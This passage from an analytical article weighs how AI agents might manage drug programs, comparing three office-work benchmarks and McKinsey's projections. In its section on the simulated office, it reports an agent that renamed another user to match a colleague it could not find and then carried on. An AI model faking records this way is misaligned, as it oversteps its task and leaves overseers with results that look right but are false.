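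Drug programs tend to run late, so an agent's forecasts should have to beat a simple rule, such as adding four weeks to the manager's date, as well as the official plan. Suppose that in week 10 the manager expects the first dose in week 34, the agent forecasts week 38, and the dose is given in week 40. The agent was closer than the manager, but the simple rule would have been just as close as the agent.

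Orchestra could have tested this on finished programs by giving the agent a customer's old emails, minutes and reports in date order, asking for a forecast at the end of each month, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. The private files are unlikely to be in the language model's training data, but a press release announcing the first dose might be, so the fairest test would use programs that reached that milestone after the training data ended.

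Any figure for hours saved should account for the time people spend checking the agent's work. If an agent saves a program manager six hours a week but the toxicologist and the accountant each spend two hours correcting its work, the company has saved two hours, and may have lost money if the toxicologist is paid much more than the program manager.

### Agents in a simulated office

Because there are no results from Orchestra, the closest evidence comes from tests of agents on other office work. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in December 2024 and updated in 2025, puts an agent in a simulated software company. The benchmark has 175 tasks, including 28 in project management and 12 in finance. The agent can use the company's internal websites and message colleagues, who are simulated by another language model.

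In one of the project management tasks, the agent has to find the work a team didn't finish in its current two-week cycle, move it to the next cycle and notify the people responsible. It also has to write a report and revise it after feedback from a manager. The task is fairly close to what Orchestra's agents did when a study slipped, except that the deadlines are for software.

The researchers divided each task into checkpoints, such as whether the agent moved the right items, and gave partial credit. The best model in the 2025 results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30% of all tasks. It completed 11 of the 28 project management tasks but only one of the 12 in finance. These samples are small and the model is more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The researchers didn't have people attempt the tasks, so there is no score for ordinary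 employees to compare with the agents' scores.

In one task, an agent needed to ask a colleague a question but couldn't find them on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name and carried on. The equivalent at a drug company would be an agent that can't find the final toxicity report and relabels a draft as final. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but this kind is hard for a reviewer to notice because the records look right afterward.

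### Finding the files and doing the work

APEX-Agents, which the AI training company Mercor released in January 2026, tests longer work with documents. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, who estimated that a typical task would take a professional an hour or two. The agent gets a simulated project with documents, spreadsheets, email and chat, and must work out which it needs. Experts wrote the grading criteria, and an agent passes only if its answer meets all of them.

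The best agent at the time of release, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 23%. Even with eight attempts at each task, no agent passed more than about 40%. Later models have done better.

Results are much more favorable on OpenAI's own benchmark, GDPval. It covers 44 occupations, including project management specialists, accountants and financial managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as producing a report, spreadsheet or presentation, along with the files needed to do them. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the professional's without knowing which was which.

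When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat professionals in 48% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 71% that December, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

| | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant tasks | Project management and finance | Financial analysis and long documents | Project management and accounting |
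| What the agent receives | A simulated company to search | A simulated project to search | A detailed request and the necessary files |
| What counts as success | Completing every checkpoint | Meeting every criterion | Matching or beating a professional |
| Human comparison | None | Experts' criteria and time estimates | A professional's finished work |
| Score given here | 30% in 2025 | 24% in January 2026 | 83% in March 2026 |

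GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 23% on APEX-Agents. One reason for the gap is that GDPval compares an AI's work with a professional's, which may also contain mistakes, so the AI can match it with work that would fail a strict list of criteria. Another reason is that GDPval provides the right files and explains the job in detail. When OpenAI tried shorter requests that left out some of this context, GPT-5 did worse.

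Orchestra's agents had to find the right contracts and emails themselves. APEX-Agents and TheAgentCompany are more realistic in this respect than GDPval, which is better evidence of how well a model can write the report once it has the facts.

In GDPval, OpenAI found that a task took a professional nearly seven hours on average, and that reviewing an AI's version took nearly two. GPT-5 succeeded in just 39% of comparisons, so having an expert review its attempt and redo the task whenever it was worse than a professional's would reduce the total time by only about 12%. With GPT-5.4's 83%, the same calculation gives an average of about three hours per task, a saving of more than half. Both figures assume that the reviewer always recognizes bad work.

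### What the tests leave out

All these tasks end within hours or days, whereas a drug program runs for years. An agent in a benchmark starts each task with correct files, but an agent that manages a schedule also has to work from its own earlier changes, which may contain errors. A program with ten schedule changes a month would have 180 entries after 18 months. If 2% of them were wrong and got past the reviewer, three or four wrong dates would have entered the plan. Later news would correct some of them, but others might affect a decision first.

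Mistakes in a benchmark also have no consequences. An agent that reads nine budgets correctly and misreads the tenth scores 90%, but that one error could lead a company to believe it can afford another trial. A company would want to know how large the errors are as well as how common. It would also want to know how often the agent says it can't find an answer, since a missing date is usually less dangerous than a false one.

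The data also differ, because benchmark designers write or collect files that contain enough information to solve the task, while a biotech's files often lack it. None of the three benchmarks includes an animal study with an ambiguous result like the enlarged liver cells.

Some of these differences could favor agents. Program managers forget what they read months earlier and make mistakes when they are tired, and a benchmark that lasts an afternoon doesn't measure that either. An agent that checks every document each night could be useful even if it were worse than a program manager at interpreting each one.

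### McKinsey's twelve months

Consultants have made much larger claims about what agents could do for drug trials. McKinsey's *Agentic AI* projects that they could shorten trials by as much as 12 months and let companies run up to twice as many with the same resources. The article gives no source or calculation for either figure, and it doesn't specify which trials could be shortened by 12 months, although some Phase 1 studies take only several months in total.

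The article does give figures for individual steps. The table applies them to the Phase 2 trial described earlier to estimate roughly what they would add up to. In that trial, 30 hospitals open over 10 months and enrollment takes 15 months. If the hospitals opened twice as fast, enrollment would take 12.5 months.

| Step | McKinsey's figure | Largest saving in our trial |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hospitals | Twice the rate | 11 weeks |
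| Building the database | From 2–3 months to under 2 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Writing the study report | From about 12 weeks to 6 | 6 weeks |
| Review of the submission | Up to 40 days less | 6 weeks |
| Total | | 34 weeks |

The total of about eight months is generous, because it assumes that time saved on any step shortens the whole process, but a company can often build its database while it waits for patients. The last saving, 40 days on preparing the submission to regulators after the trial, is a target, since McKinsey describes the agents for that step as still in development. A larger trial that took 20 months to open at its hospitals could save another two and a half months, bringing the total closer to a year.

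Companies in general are even less likely to double the number of trials they run. McKinsey expects agents to cut the staff needed to start a study by 30% to 50%, which could free people to work on other trials. But if every company ran twice as many trials, they would compete for the same patients and enrollment would probably take longer.

One figure in the table comes from an actual deployment. McKinsey and a large drug company, which it doesn't name, built a system of agents that plans which data to extract, runs analyses and drafts clinical study reports. The time from locking the trial's database to finishing the report fell from around 12 weeks to six, and drafting errors fell by half. This is more useful than a projection, but McKinsey doesn't say in its article how many reports the figures cover, who counted the errors or whether the company changed anything else at the same time.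 McKinsey also sells this kind of work.

Writing a study report suits current agents well because the data are complete by then, the format is standard, and experts read the whole document before it goes to a regulator. In these respects it resembles a GDPval task. Orchestra's agents had to follow a drug program while the facts were still changing. Their work was closer to that of another system in the article, a trial management "co-pilot" at a leading drug company. Its agents monitor hospital openings, enrollment and data management, identify hospitals that are falling behind, and suggest what to do. McKinsey says they help keep trials on schedule but gives no figure for the time saved.

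The article's larger projections also depend on changes that few of Orchestra's likely customers could make, such as a biotech with fifteen employees and one drug. McKinsey argues that to get the full benefit, a company needs more than 30 specialized agents, a central team to build and run them, and a new way of conducting trials.
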